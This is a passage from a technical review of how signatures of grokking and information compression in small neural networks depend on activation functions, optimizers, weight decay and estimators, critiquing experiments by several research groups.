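A researcher could also measure the size of the effect by splitting each column of $FB$ into the unit's own term, $B_{jj}f_j$, and the sum of the terms from all other units. Carrying the two parts separately through the rest of the gradient, including $\phi'$, would show how much each contributes to the change in the weights. Some evidence suggests that the other units' contribution may be modest. In Tian's runs, $F^\top F$ stayed diagonal to within 8% throughout training, which Tian cites in support of treating the units as independent. Xu found an off-diagonal ratio below 0.04 in the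 repeated experiment. These figures don't replace the measurement, because an average can hide strong interactions between a few units, and many weak interactions can add up. The 200 pairs that Xu examined are also about 0.01% of the 2.1 million in the network.

The intuitive version of the theorem, that similar units repel, can fail, as the three-unit example shows. Two measurements would therefore be informative in a way that agreement with the sign rule is not: the share of the most similar pairs for which $B_{jl}$ is negative, and whether the same pairs separate over time. The published figures suggest that similar units do not separate, since the similarity of the top 200 pairs rose from 0.20 to 0.64 under the square and was higher still under ReLU. However, Xu selected the pairs anew at each checkpoint, and repulsion may be present but outweighed by other influences, such as units converging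 on the same frequency.

The strongest evidence would come from removing the interaction between hidden units during training. The network is small enough to compute the hidden layer's gradient from the formula at every step and set the off-diagonal entries of $B$ to zero, so that units no longer affect one another through it. Training ReLU networks with and without those entries, from the same seeds and with the same overall gradient size, would show whether repulsion affects when they grok or how many hidden units end up as near-duplicates. If it affected neither, the lack of an alarm under ReLU would no longer count as a missed detection of a process that shapes learning. The same intervention could be run with the square activation, where the detector works. If $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ still rose sharply without the off-diagonal entries, the detector's 15 alarms would be evidence of something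 other than repulsion.

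## Evidence from changing one component of the training setup

To test whether a detector is general, a researcher can change one component of the setting, keep everything else the same, and check whether the signature still appears. Xu ran a one-factor experiment of this kind by swapping the square activation for ReLU. If the mechanism operates in both settings but the signature appears in only one, the changed component is responsible for the difference. One-factor experiments are therefore good at finding counterexamples, but they are weaker evidence that a signature is general, because the effect of changing one component can depend on the others.

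### How components interact

Suppose a researcher measures an outcome $Y$, such as the delay before grokking, for two activation functions $a_0$ and $a_1$ and two values of weight decay $b_0$ and $b_1$. The interaction between the two components is

$$I = \big[Y(a_1,b_1)-Y(a_0,b_1)\big]-\big[Y(a_1,b_0)-Y(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

An experiment that swaps the activation function at weight decay $b_0$ measures only the second bracket. If $I$ is zero, the swap has the same effect at $b_1$. Otherwise, the effect there may be smaller, absent or reversed. Changing one component at a time also leaves most combinations unmeasured. Ten components with two possible values each make 1,024 settings, and changing each component once from a common starting point covers 11 of them.

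Whether two components interact can depend on the unit of measurement. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) analyses gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ and a small penalty of strength $\beta$ on the weights. The network first fits the training data with weights near their starting values. The gradient of the training loss is then close to zero, so each step moves the weights by roughly $\alpha\beta$ times the slope of the penalty. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/(\alpha\beta)$. If the penalty favours solutions that generalize, this number of steps is the grokking delay.

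Suppose the delay is 10,000 steps and halving $\beta$ raises it to 20,000. With a learning rate ten times smaller, halving $\beta$ raises the delay from 100,000 steps to 200,000. The two components interact strongly if the effect is measured in added steps, but not if it is measured as a ratio, because halving $\beta$ doubles the delay in both cases. A detector with a fixed window, such as Xu's, which looks for a rise within 25 epochs, could therefore miss a slower version of the same signature just because the learning rate was lower.

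Manir and Rupa weren't testing this formula, but one of their weight-decay sweeps fits it well. Four-layer MLPs trained with SGD had mean delays of 220,000, 45,333 and 25,333 steps at weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. Multiplying each delay by its weight decay gives a nearly constant 22, 23 and 25. Their transformers, trained with AdamW, don't follow the formula. The mean delay fell from 202,667 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 to 35,333 at 0.5, rose to 44,000 at 1.0 and 65,333 at 2.0, and fell again to 24,000 at 5.0. Each value had three seeds and the delays varied widely, so some of these changes are probably noise. Still, a researcher who doubled the weight decay once in one of these networks could not have predicted the effect of doubling it in the other.

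### Normalization and the timing of compression

In the most careful one-factor experiment on a grokking signature, Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector. Truong used the version of the formula that squares the singular values.

The preprint defines two times, which Truong calls clocks. The grokking clock is the first step at which median test accuracy reaches 90%. After that step, effective rank still has to fall to a floor, which is its value over the last tenth of training. The compression clock is the first step at which it has completed 90% of that remaining fall.

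In the main experiment, Truong trained two-layer GELU MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six seeds per condition. Each condition held the total weight norm at a fixed multiple of the norm that a freely trained network has when it groks. The paper reports that effective rank at the grokking step was 3–5 times its final value, with a median of 3.3, though some of its rounded examples fall outside that range (about 50 to 7 in the fastest conditions and 10 to 4 in the slowest). Grokking and the end of compression, the fall in effective rank, were a median of 18,000 steps apart for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks took to grok. For addition, the gap shrinks to 11,500 steps if compression counts as complete after 80% of the fall and grows to 24,750 if the cut-off is 95%.

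Effective rank at the grokking step did not show which network would later compress. With the norm at 1.00 times the reference, effective rank was 46 at the grokking step and 42 at the end of training. At 1.05 times the reference, it fell from 48 to 12. Truong also claims in the abstract that measuring at the grokking step reverses the trend across norms, but the Spearman correlations in the appendix contradict this. On a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones, the correlation between norm and effective rank was −0.97 at the grokking step and −1.0 at the end, so larger norms went with lower effective rank both times.

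To find out what controls the timing, Truong trained three kinds of network under ordinary weight decay and computed the fraction of compression complete by the grokking step:

$$\frac{r_{\text{init}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{init}} - r_{\text{floor}}}.$$

| Network | Fraction complete at grokking | Effective rank at grokking, relative to final value |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | 1.5 |
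| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | 3.2 |

If a matrix's effective rank falls from 50 to 10 over training, a fraction of 0.87 corresponds to a rank of about 15 at the grokking step, and 0.25 corresponds to a rank of 40. A detector that requires a rank below 20 at that step would register compression without LayerNorm but not with it, although both matrices end at 10.

Only the two transformers differ from each other in a single component. The MLP also has a different activation function, and Truong trained it with a different set of weight decays, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.87 can't be attributed to attention. The LayerNorm result comes from a few seeds and 60,000 steps of training, and Truong describes 3.2 as the least well-supported number in the preprint.

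Truong also concludes that LayerNorm lengthens the gap between the clocks, but the fraction measures how much compression remains, not how long compression takes. In a larger set of transformers without LayerNorm, the median gap was 27,000 steps, compared with 18,000 for the MLP. The transformers' gap was shorter only relative to the time the networks took to grok (0.63 times that period, compared with 1.00 for the MLP).

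### Taking LayerNorm apart

LayerNorm is one component in the code, but it subtracts the mean of a vector of activations, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies by learned gains. A transformer typically does this at several points. The experiment that changes only LayerNorm shows that it matters, but not which operation or location is responsible.

Truong suspected the division, which makes a layer insensitive to the scale of its input. A network might therefore predict correctly while its embedding still used many directions, and compress the embedding later as the weight norm changed. To test this, Truong trained a transformer with root-mean-square normalization only on the embedding, rescaling each vector without subtracting the mean or applying gains. Before the run, Truong predicted that the fraction complete at grokking would be below 0.40 and that the correlation between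 weight norm and effective rank after grokking would be below −0.30.

The correlation was −0.56, as predicted, but the fraction was 0.90, about the same as with no normalization, so Truong rejected the explanation. If the correlation had been the only prediction, the result would have supported the explanation. This is a good reason to test the effect of interest directly instead of a pattern that usually accompanies it. The control rules out rescaling at the embedding as a sufficient cause, but a LayerNorm transformer also rescales activations deeper in the network, and Truong did not test that or the other parts separately.

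### Which of Truong's results carried over

Truong then trained transformers without LayerNorm to convergence at seven fixed norms, with three seeds each. Of the 21 runs, 16 reached 90% test accuracy. In 92% of the runs that generalized and whose effective rank had levelled off, the embedding's effective rank was higher at the grokking step than at the end. The median ratio was 1.34, compared with 3.3 for the MLP. For the transformer's output matrix, it was 1.48. The effect had the same direction in both architectures, but a correction factor estimated on the MLP would be badly wrong for the transformer.

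A second finding from the MLPs did not hold in the transformer. In the MLPs, a larger fixed norm always led to a lower final effective rank, with a Spearman correlation of −1.0 on both tasks. Truong calls this the depth law and describes the transformer experiment as a pre-registered test of whether it is general. In the transformer, the correlation was +0.14 for the embedding, +0.42 for the output matrix and +0.82 for the activations. Only the activation result was statistically significant, and it ran opposite to the depth law. The MLP ordering was perfect across nine conditions and repeated on a second task, but all the conditions shared the same architecture.

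Truong also argues that the law reverses under ordinary weight decay, where final effective rank rose with the strength of the decay. This comparison is less convincing because stronger decay usually produces a smaller norm, which under the original law should go with a higher effective rank. The direct comparison of final norm with final effective rank gave a correlation of +0.4 under ordinary weight decay, which fails to support the law but is only weak evidence of a reversal.

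A metric can change again after it levels off. In MLPs with a weight decay of 0.5, effective rank was about 22 at the grokking step and then stayed level. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and effective rank fell to about 4. Truong's procedure now checks that the metric has levelled off before treating its value as final. A run that ended during the first plateau would still pass that check, so the only protection is to train for longer than seems necessary.

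### Activation function, weight decay and depth

Manir and Rupa provide the clearest example of an interaction. They trained four-layer MLPs for 400,000 steps with three activation functions in two configurations, using five seeds each. Sweep A used a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.002 and 256 hidden units per layer. Sweep B used a learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 512 hidden units per layer.

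| Activation | Sweep A: runs that grokked | Sweep A: mean delay | Sweep B: runs that grokked | Sweep B: mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 266,000 | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 242,667 | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |

A researcher who had run only Sweep A would have concluded that GELU prevents grokking, while one who had run only Sweep B would have concluded that it makes grokking four times faster. The average delays exclude runs that did not grok, which makes any activation function with many failures look better than it is. The same caution applies to Xu's result, since Xu compared the square activation with ReLU at only one weight decay, and to disputes over information compression that depend on replacing tanh with ReLU.

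Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to weight decay, which they think was too strong in Sweep A for GELU networks to fit even their training data. The table can't establish that weight decay was the cause, because learning rate and width also changed between the sweeps. The sweeps cover only two of the eight configurations possible with two values for each of these three components.

In their separate weight-decay sweep, with Sweep B's learning rate and width, GELU networks grokked in all three seeds at a weight decay of 0.001, but none reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps at 0.002. In that configuration, raising weight decay alone was enough to stop GELU networks from learning. Manir and Rupa ran no such sweep for ReLU or tanh, so the result doesn't show whether GELU is more sensitive to weight decay than those functions.

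Depth also affects whether networks grok. With the learning rate, weight decay and width of Sweep A, two-layer GELU networks grokked in 4 of 5 seeds, while four-layer networks never did. Manir and Rupa state in their abstract that four-layer MLPs consistently fail to grok, and that eight-layer networks recover with the help of architectural stabilization. But all five four-layer GELU networks in Sweep B grokked, so the failure is specific to one combination of depth, weight decay, learning rate and width.

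The eight-layer networks grokked in 3 of 5 seeds, but they also had twice the width, LayerNorm, a cap on the size of the gradient, and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Any of these changes could explain the recovery.

### "Matched" architectures with different optimizers

Manir and Rupa also report that transformers and MLPs grok at almost the same speed under "matched hyperparameters", with mean delays of 50,800 and 45,600 steps, a ratio of 1.11. However, the two models' hyperparameters were different. The transformer had one layer and used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. The MLP had four layers and used SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The transformer also received the two input vectors as a sequence, whereas the MLP received their sum, which makes $a+b$ and $b+a$ identical from the start.

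The same weight decay value has different effects in different optimizers, so giving both networks the same numbers would not have solved the problem. Manir and Rupa stress that the best weight decay for the transformer (5.0) was 5,000 times the best value for the MLP (0.001). AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times the weight decay, which is 0.5% for the transformer. The same product is 0.003% for the MLP, but momentum raises it to about 0.03%, because standard implementations of SGD include weight decay in the updates that momentum accumulates. On this measure, the transformer's weights shrink about 17 times as fast as the MLP's.

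When Manir and Rupa tuned weight decay separately for each architecture, the mean delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 26,800 for the MLP, a ratio of 1.90. They call this the definitive comparison, but their abstract still gives 1.11. They attribute the change to a poorly chosen weight decay for the transformer in the first comparison, but the transformer's five-seed mean was 50,800 steps at both weight decays, so the whole change came from the MLP. A poor choice for the transformer would also have made the original gap larger than the tuned one.

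The misunderstanding seems to come from the screening stage, in which the transformer averaged 24,000 steps over three seeds at a weight decay of 5.0, which would have made it slightly faster than the MLP. But picking the best of five noisy averages tends to select one that is low by chance, and the average roughly doubled with five seeds. The standard deviation was then 38,745 steps, so the study can't show which architecture groks faster. The more important problem for detectors is that these MLPs and transformers also used different optimizers. If a detector failed when moved from the MLPs to the transformers, either the architecture or the optimizer could be the cause.

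### Weight norm as a signature

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, is another candidate signature. According to Truong, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) describes grokking as a slow drift from a large starting norm to one at which the network generalizes. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) adds that the *Omnigrok* experiments induced grokking on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights.

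Manir and Rupa propose a common threshold for grokking in the root-mean-square (RMS) weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. They recorded the RMS weight of six networks at the grokking step. For the five networks with a width of 512, it averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 14.5% of that mean. From this, they conclude that the threshold doesn't depend on architecture, activation function or optimizer. The parameter counts and total norms below follow from the layer sizes they give.

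| Network | RMS weight at grokking | Parameters (millions) | Total norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer GELU MLP, width 256 | 0.0695 | 0.18 | 30 |
| Four-layer GELU MLP, weight decay 0.0005 | 0.0236 | 1.15 | 25 |
| Four-layer GELU MLP, weight decay 0.001 | 0.0225 | 1.15 | 24 |
| Four-layer ReLU MLP, weight decay 0.0005 | 0.0219 | 1.15 | 23 |
| Transformer, weight decay 1.0 | 0.0254 | 3.25 | 46 |
| Transformer, weight decay 5.0 | 0.0160 | 3.25 | 29 |

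Each row is a single seed. The two transformers, which differ only in weight decay, have the highest and lowest values of the five wide networks, a factor of 1.6 apart. Including the narrow MLP raises the variation from 14.5% to 60%. Manir and Rupa leave it out because a network with fewer weights should need larger weights. That is reasonable, and using the total norm corrects for the difference in size. The narrow MLP's total norm is close to the others, but one transformer's is far off, and the variation among the five wide networks rises to 28%. Neither version of the norm gives a common threshold for all six networks.

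Agreement among the norms would also be weak evidence of a threshold. Manir and Rupa describe the norm as falling quickly to a low plateau, with grokking near the bottom. A network that grokked at any time on the plateau would have much the same norm, even if the norm had no effect on grokking. Manir and Rupa recorded no networks that failed to grok, and such networks might have reached the same plateau.

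They also report that GELU networks reach the threshold 6.9 times as fast as ReLU networks, but this compares ReLU at a weight decay of 0.0005 with GELU at 0.001. When both use 0.0005, the GELU network's delay is 54,000 steps instead of 26,000, and the ratio falls to 3.3. Halving the weight decay roughly doubled the delay, as the $1/(\alpha\beta)$ formula predicts, so about half of the apparent effect of the activation function came from weight decay.

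Removing weight decay is the stronger test. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP with 100 hidden units on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose.

They propose that grokking occurs when a network starts with lazy learning, as in the first of Tian's three stages, and learns features only later. To test this without changing the starting norm, they multiplied the network's output by a constant $\alpha$ (not the learning rate above). A large $\alpha$ makes training lazier because a small change in the weights changes the output a lot. The delay increased with $\alpha$, both on handwritten digits and in a transformer of the kind Nanda and colleagues studied. An $\alpha$ of 0.15 almost completely removed the delay in the transformer.

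The starting norm also appears to act by changing how lazily the network trains. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights makes training lazier by about as much as multiplying the output by four. On this account, *Omnigrok* found a real effect of weight norm, but changing the norm is one of several ways to change laziness.

This experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ speeds up early changes in the output by a factor of $\alpha^2$, so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the early speed of training constant. If they had changed only $\alpha$, any difference could have come from the speed. Researchers therefore have to choose which quantity to hold fixed, and that choice isn't always obvious from the list of hyperparameters.

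The weight norm can rise during grokking even when training penalizes the weights. Notsawo and colleagues trained a ReLU MLP on addition modulo 97 and replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute values of the weights or the sum of the singular values of the weight matrices. The network grokked under both penalties. With the absolute-value penalty, the usual weight norm rose without harming test accuracy. In a separate task, recovering a vector with few nonzero entries from a limited number of measurements, weight decay alone produced an abrupt change in test error that didn't lead to generalization.

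A falling weight norm is therefore not a general sign of grokking across setups that include training without weight decay or with a different penalty. It could still be a sign of one mechanism, weight decay shrinking the weights. Kumar and colleagues trained their MLP without weight decay, so a norm detector that did not flag that run would be right that this mechanism was absent but would miss the grokking.

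### Loss oscillations and the optimizer

After training loss comes close to zero, it sometimes spikes and falls again in a repeating cycle. Thilak and colleagues named this pattern the slingshot in 2022. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Thilak and colleagues found that grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots and was absent without them.

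Spikes can occur when training steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. Along a direction in which the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, a gradient step with learning rate $\epsilon$ changes $x$ to $(1-\epsilon\lambda)x$. If $\epsilon\lambda$ exceeds 2, the step moves $x$ further from the minimum and the loss rises. Notsawo and colleagues found that one direction of very high curvature dominated between slingshots, and the weights hardly moved until a gradient spike made them jump.

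They used the association to predict grokking early in training. They trained two-layer transformers with AdamW over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and measured the spectral energy of the training loss over the first 400 steps. For a signal with zero mean, this is its variance over time. They then compared heat maps of this energy and of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. The maps looked similar, so they concluded that early oscillations can indicate whether a network will grok. If so, the predictor would avoid most of the computation needed to find settings that lead to grokking.

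The comparison doesn't show how well the alarm would work, because Notsawo and colleagues give no threshold for it and no rates of false alarms or missed detections. They count every network that generalizes as grokking, even those that do so without a delay, so the maps describe generalization within 10,000 steps. They also note that large learning rates increase oscillations without leading directly to grokking.

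It is also unclear how much of the measured energy comes from oscillations. In Notsawo and colleagues' example of a network that grokked, training accuracy was close to perfect before step 300, so most of the drop in loss happens inside the 400-step window. A steady fall from 4.6 (the loss from guessing among 97 answers) to zero has a variance of about 1.8, while an oscillation of ±0.5 has a variance of about 0.13. Unless something removes the downward trend, the predictor mostly measures how quickly the network memorizes its training data. Notsawo and colleagues describe a filter for this purpose, but they call it a low-pass filter, which would keep the trend and remove the oscillations. They may have meant a high-pass filter.

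A grid over two hyperparameters reveals interactions better than a one-factor experiment does. But learning rate and weight decay affect both the early loss curve and the chance of generalizing, so the maps of oscillations and grokking could look alike even if the two had no direct connection. A more useful test would hold both hyperparameters fixed, at values where some seeds grok and others don't, and check whether the early loss curve predicts which seeds grok.

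Notsawo and colleagues also tried to reduce the slingshots by capping the size of the gradient. The spikes shrank, and the network still generalized, but later. This is weak evidence against slingshots as a cause, because some spikes remained and a cap also slows training directly. Kumar and colleagues' MLP is a better counterexample because it grokked under plain gradient descent, which shows that grokking in general doesn't require an effect specific to adaptive optimizers. But plain gradient descent can also produce spikes when the learning rate is high enough, so ruling out all oscillations would require checking the loss curve.

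Manir and Rupa use slingshots to explain why their transformers varied more from seed to seed than their MLPs, and they single out one transformer with a delay of 76,000 steps. But they report no measurements of slingshots, and another transformer in the same group had a delay of 74,000 steps. All of their transformers used AdamW and all of their MLPs used SGD, so the extra variation could come from the optimizer, the architecture or the combination of the two.

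## Evidence from changing the measuring procedure: the dispute over information compression

Truong, like Manir and Rupa, changed the networks being trained. A researcher can also keep the same network and change how the detector computes its statistic. If the signature then disappears, the network can't be the reason. Xu's sweep over window lengths was a small test of this kind. A much longer one began in 2017, when two researchers reported that neural networks spend most of their training discarding information about their inputs. Others then failed to find this in networks with a different activation function, and it took years to work out how much of the disagreement came from the networks and how much from the measurements.

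### Mutual information and the information plane

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy in bits is $H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 4,096 equally likely patterns has an entropy of 12 bits. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

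$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X\mid T) = H(T) - H(T\mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the network's input, $T$ is the list of activations in one layer, and $Y$ is the right answer. The information plane is a graph with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves up during training as its activations reveal more about the answer, and left as they reveal less about the input.

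### The claim of two phases

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks on a yes-or-no task with 12 binary inputs, which give 4,096 possible patterns. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and treated each combination of bins as one value of $T$. They repeated this for 50 random starts.

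For the first few hundred of about 10,000 training epochs, the layers gained information about the answer (the fitting phase). For the rest of training, they lost information about the input (the compression phase). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that noise in SGD causes this loss. In their account, once the training error is small, random differences between batches dominate the gradients, so the weights drift at random and the layers lose details of the input. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. They also wrote that the two phases seemed to be a general property of SGD training, but that this needed checking on larger problems.

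One of their own results fits poorly with the idea that compression helps. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the answer, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

### The replication with ReLU

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training. Softsign, which flattens more gently than tanh, produced modest compression, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, produced none. They attributed the compression to saturation. Tanh is nearly flat for large positive and negative sums, so as the weights grow, the outputs cluster near −1 and 1.

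They also tested the proposed cause, the randomness of SGD, by computing each gradient from all the training examples, which removes that randomness, and found that tanh networks still compressed. Because the experiment changed only how the gradient was computed, it is good evidence against noise as the cause. The link to generalization also looked weak. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted, and linear networks did not compress, although they generalized well or badly depending on the amount of data.

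The comparison between tanh and ReLU is less clean, because it changed the binning as well as the activation function. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so 30 bins between −1 and 1 can't cover them. Saxe and colleagues instead used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations seen during training. They checked the result with two other estimators, one that adds imaginary noise of a fixed size to the activations and one based on distances between neighbouring points, and the pattern held on the original task. Their evidence from handwritten digits is harder to interpret, because the text states that tanh networks compressed, while a figure caption describes a tanh network with no compression except in its final layer.

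### One unit and four sets of bins

Saxe and colleagues also use a model with one hidden unit to show how the bins affect the estimate. The input $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the unit computes $h = f(wx)$. The input determines which bin $h$ falls in, so $H(T\mid X)$ is zero and the estimated mutual information equals $H(T)$, the entropy of the binned output $T$.

With tanh and 30 bins, the top bin holds outputs above 14/15. At a weight of 1, an input must exceed 1.68 to reach it, and 4.6% of inputs do. At a weight of 10, the threshold is only 0.168, so 43% of inputs land in the top bin and another 43% in the bottom one. As the weight keeps growing, the outputs approach an even split between these two bins, and the entropy approaches 1 bit. The first column below shows the results of this calculation, and the others repeat it with different bins or with ReLU. All bins are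 1/15 wide at a weight of 1, and in the other columns they extend as far as the values do.

| Weight | Tanh, equal bins on the output | Tanh, equal bins on the weighted sum | ReLU, equal bins on the output | ReLU, bins that widen with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 bits | 2.66 bits | 1.14 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 1 | 4.88 | 5.95 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 9.28 | 5.11 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 12.60 | 6.80 | 3.33 |

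With equal bins on the output, tanh shows a rise and then a fall, while ReLU shows only a rise, which is the contrast Saxe and colleagues reported. But the same tanh unit shows no fall if the bins are equally spaced on the weighted sum $wx$, which makes them very narrow near −1 and 1 in the output. Any invertible activation function would give the same numbers with these bins, because the bins depend only on $wx$. When Saxe and colleagues applied bins of this kind to the full tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers.

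The rise in entropy with ReLU also depends on the bins. Multiplying the weight by ten multiplies every ReLU output by ten, so the entropy rises only because the bins stay the same width. If the bins widen in proportion, the entropy doesn't change.

Analyzing a single unit misses other sources of compression. In a layer with several units, for example, entropy can also fall because the units' outputs become more alike.

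### Why the true value could not have fallen

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that a better estimator can't settle the matter, because the true mutual information between the inputs and the activations does not change during training. Tanh never gives two different weighted sums exactly the same output, so with 4,096 distinct input patterns, almost any choice of weights gives 4,096 distinct lists of activations. Each list identifies its input, so the mutual information is 12 bits before, during and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite.

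The fall in the 2017 curves therefore can't have been a fall in mutual information. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the estimand was constant and all the change came from the estimator. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed that the estimates approach 12 bits at every epoch as the bins become narrower. When Saxe and colleagues binned the activations at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout. The abstract of a later version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* attributes the compression claims to the assumptions researchers make to get a finite number.

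ReLU, by contrast, turns every negative sum into zero, so it can lose information even with infinite precision. Therefore, only ReLU allows real compression of the two activation functions, yet Saxe and colleagues found no compression with it.

### Clustering and loss of information

To find out what the curves had measured, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks in which mutual information is finite and depends on the weights, by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit during and after training. If two inputs produce activations much closer together than the size of the noise, later layers really can't tell them apart. On handwritten digits, the network made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

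Their smallest example is one noisy tanh unit with four equally likely inputs: −3, −1, 1 and 3. The first three belong to one class and the last to the other. As the unit learns to separate the classes, its outputs for the first three inputs move closer together until the noise makes them indistinguishable. The output carries 2 bits of information about the input when all four values can be distinguished, and 0.81 bits after three of them have merged.

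The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network. Information about the input fell as the activations for inputs with the same answer gathered into tight clusters. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the tanh units from saturating, both the clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. Compression also occurred without saturation, in a network with no nonlinearity and in a two-unit example with leaky ReLU, which never flattens completely. They chose the starting weights of the two-unit example to show the effect. In ordinary ReLU networks they found almost no compression. Some outputs gathered at zero, but the positive ones spread further apart, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

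The entropy of binned activations rose and fell along with these changes, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had measured clustering. Activations cluster when they move close together, but information is lost only if nothing later in the network could tell two inputs apart. A later layer with large enough weights can still separate outputs of 0.9990 and 0.9991, even though they share a bin. An alarm based on the 2017 curves was therefore correct as a sign of clustering but false as a sign of information loss.

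Clustering can also occur without either number falling. With larger noise, inputs within a class were already indistinguishable before the clusters tightened, so tightening removed little further information. In a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) trained on handwritten digits, the binned entropy stayed close to its maximum in every layer, even with only two bins per unit. Yet distances between activations showed clear clusters by class in the later layers.

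### Estimators that adapt to the activations

*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) reports that the researchers who made the original claim rejected the ReLU result during the public review of the 2018 paper. They argued that the paper had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and they presented a ReLU network with both phases.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a problem with using one set of bins for a ReLU network throughout training. The largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so in a layer with small activations, most values fall into the lowest bin and the estimator barely registers changes among them. Chelombiev and colleagues tried two remedies. One sets new bin edges for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin holds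 the same number of distinct activation values. The other adds noise, only in the calculation, in proportion to the layer's largest activation.

In one ReLU network, both remedies revealed compression that the fixed versions had missed. With other random starts of the same network, some layers compressed before they fitted, some only fitted, and some did neither. Averaged over 50 starts, the ReLU curves were nearly flat, which hid the compression in individual runs. Three other activation functions that don't saturate at both ends (ELU, Swish and a shifted version of softplus) compressed on average, though less than tanh. A penalty on the squared weights made ReLU networks compress strongly.

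These estimators also rely on assumptions, and Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive them rigorously. In a layer with a single tanh unit whose outputs are all distinct, bins with equal numbers of values would give the same entropy at every weight, so the fall in the table above would disappear. Chelombiev and colleagues still found strong compression in tanh networks, so it must have had another source, such as units becoming more alike or outputs so close to 1 that the computer stored them as the same number.

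### Networks with rounded activations

Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that round every activation to one of 256 levels before passing it to the next layer. Bins added afterwards discard differences that the network can still use, but here the next layer receives only the rounded values. This let the team compute the mutual information exactly for a finite dataset, instead of estimating it.

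On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed under both tanh and ReLU. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier layers stayed almost constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer had a compression phase. Binning alone therefore does not explain the difference between the activation functions. However, these results are averages over 50 runs, and averaging had hidden compression in Chelombiev and colleagues' ReLU networks.

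The result for ReLU also depended on the architecture and task. When Lorenzen and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits with a hidden layer of two units, they saw small compression phases in its hidden layers. In wider networks, 256 levels per unit kept nearly every input distinct, so the information stayed at its maximum and the plane was uninformative. Coarser rounding to 16 levels made more layers distinguishable on the 2017 task, but the networks fitted the data less well. Exact computation thus works best in networks small or coarse enough to lose information, so it is hard to extend to the networks people normally use.

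They also varied the number of bins on ordinary, unrounded networks. Tanh layers showed both phases with 30, 100 and 256 bins where the layers could be told apart. With ReLU and 30 bins, later layers appeared to contain more information about the answer than the earlier layers that fed them. This is impossible for true mutual information, because a layer can't add information about the answer that its input lacks. A violation of this rule is a useful warning sign, but an estimate that satisfies it can still be misleading.

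### Where the question stands

The evidence supports neither the original claim nor the claim that compression is an artefact of tanh. Tanh networks can train without compressing, as they did under Goldfeld and colleagues' penalty, and ReLU networks sometimes compress. The evidence doesn't support calling compression an artefact of binning either, because tanh and ReLU still differed in the exact computation. The activation function and the estimator interact in the sense of the previous section, because the effect of swapping tanh for ReLU depends on how a researcher places the bins. A swap measured with one estimator therefore can't show which part of the difference comes from the network.

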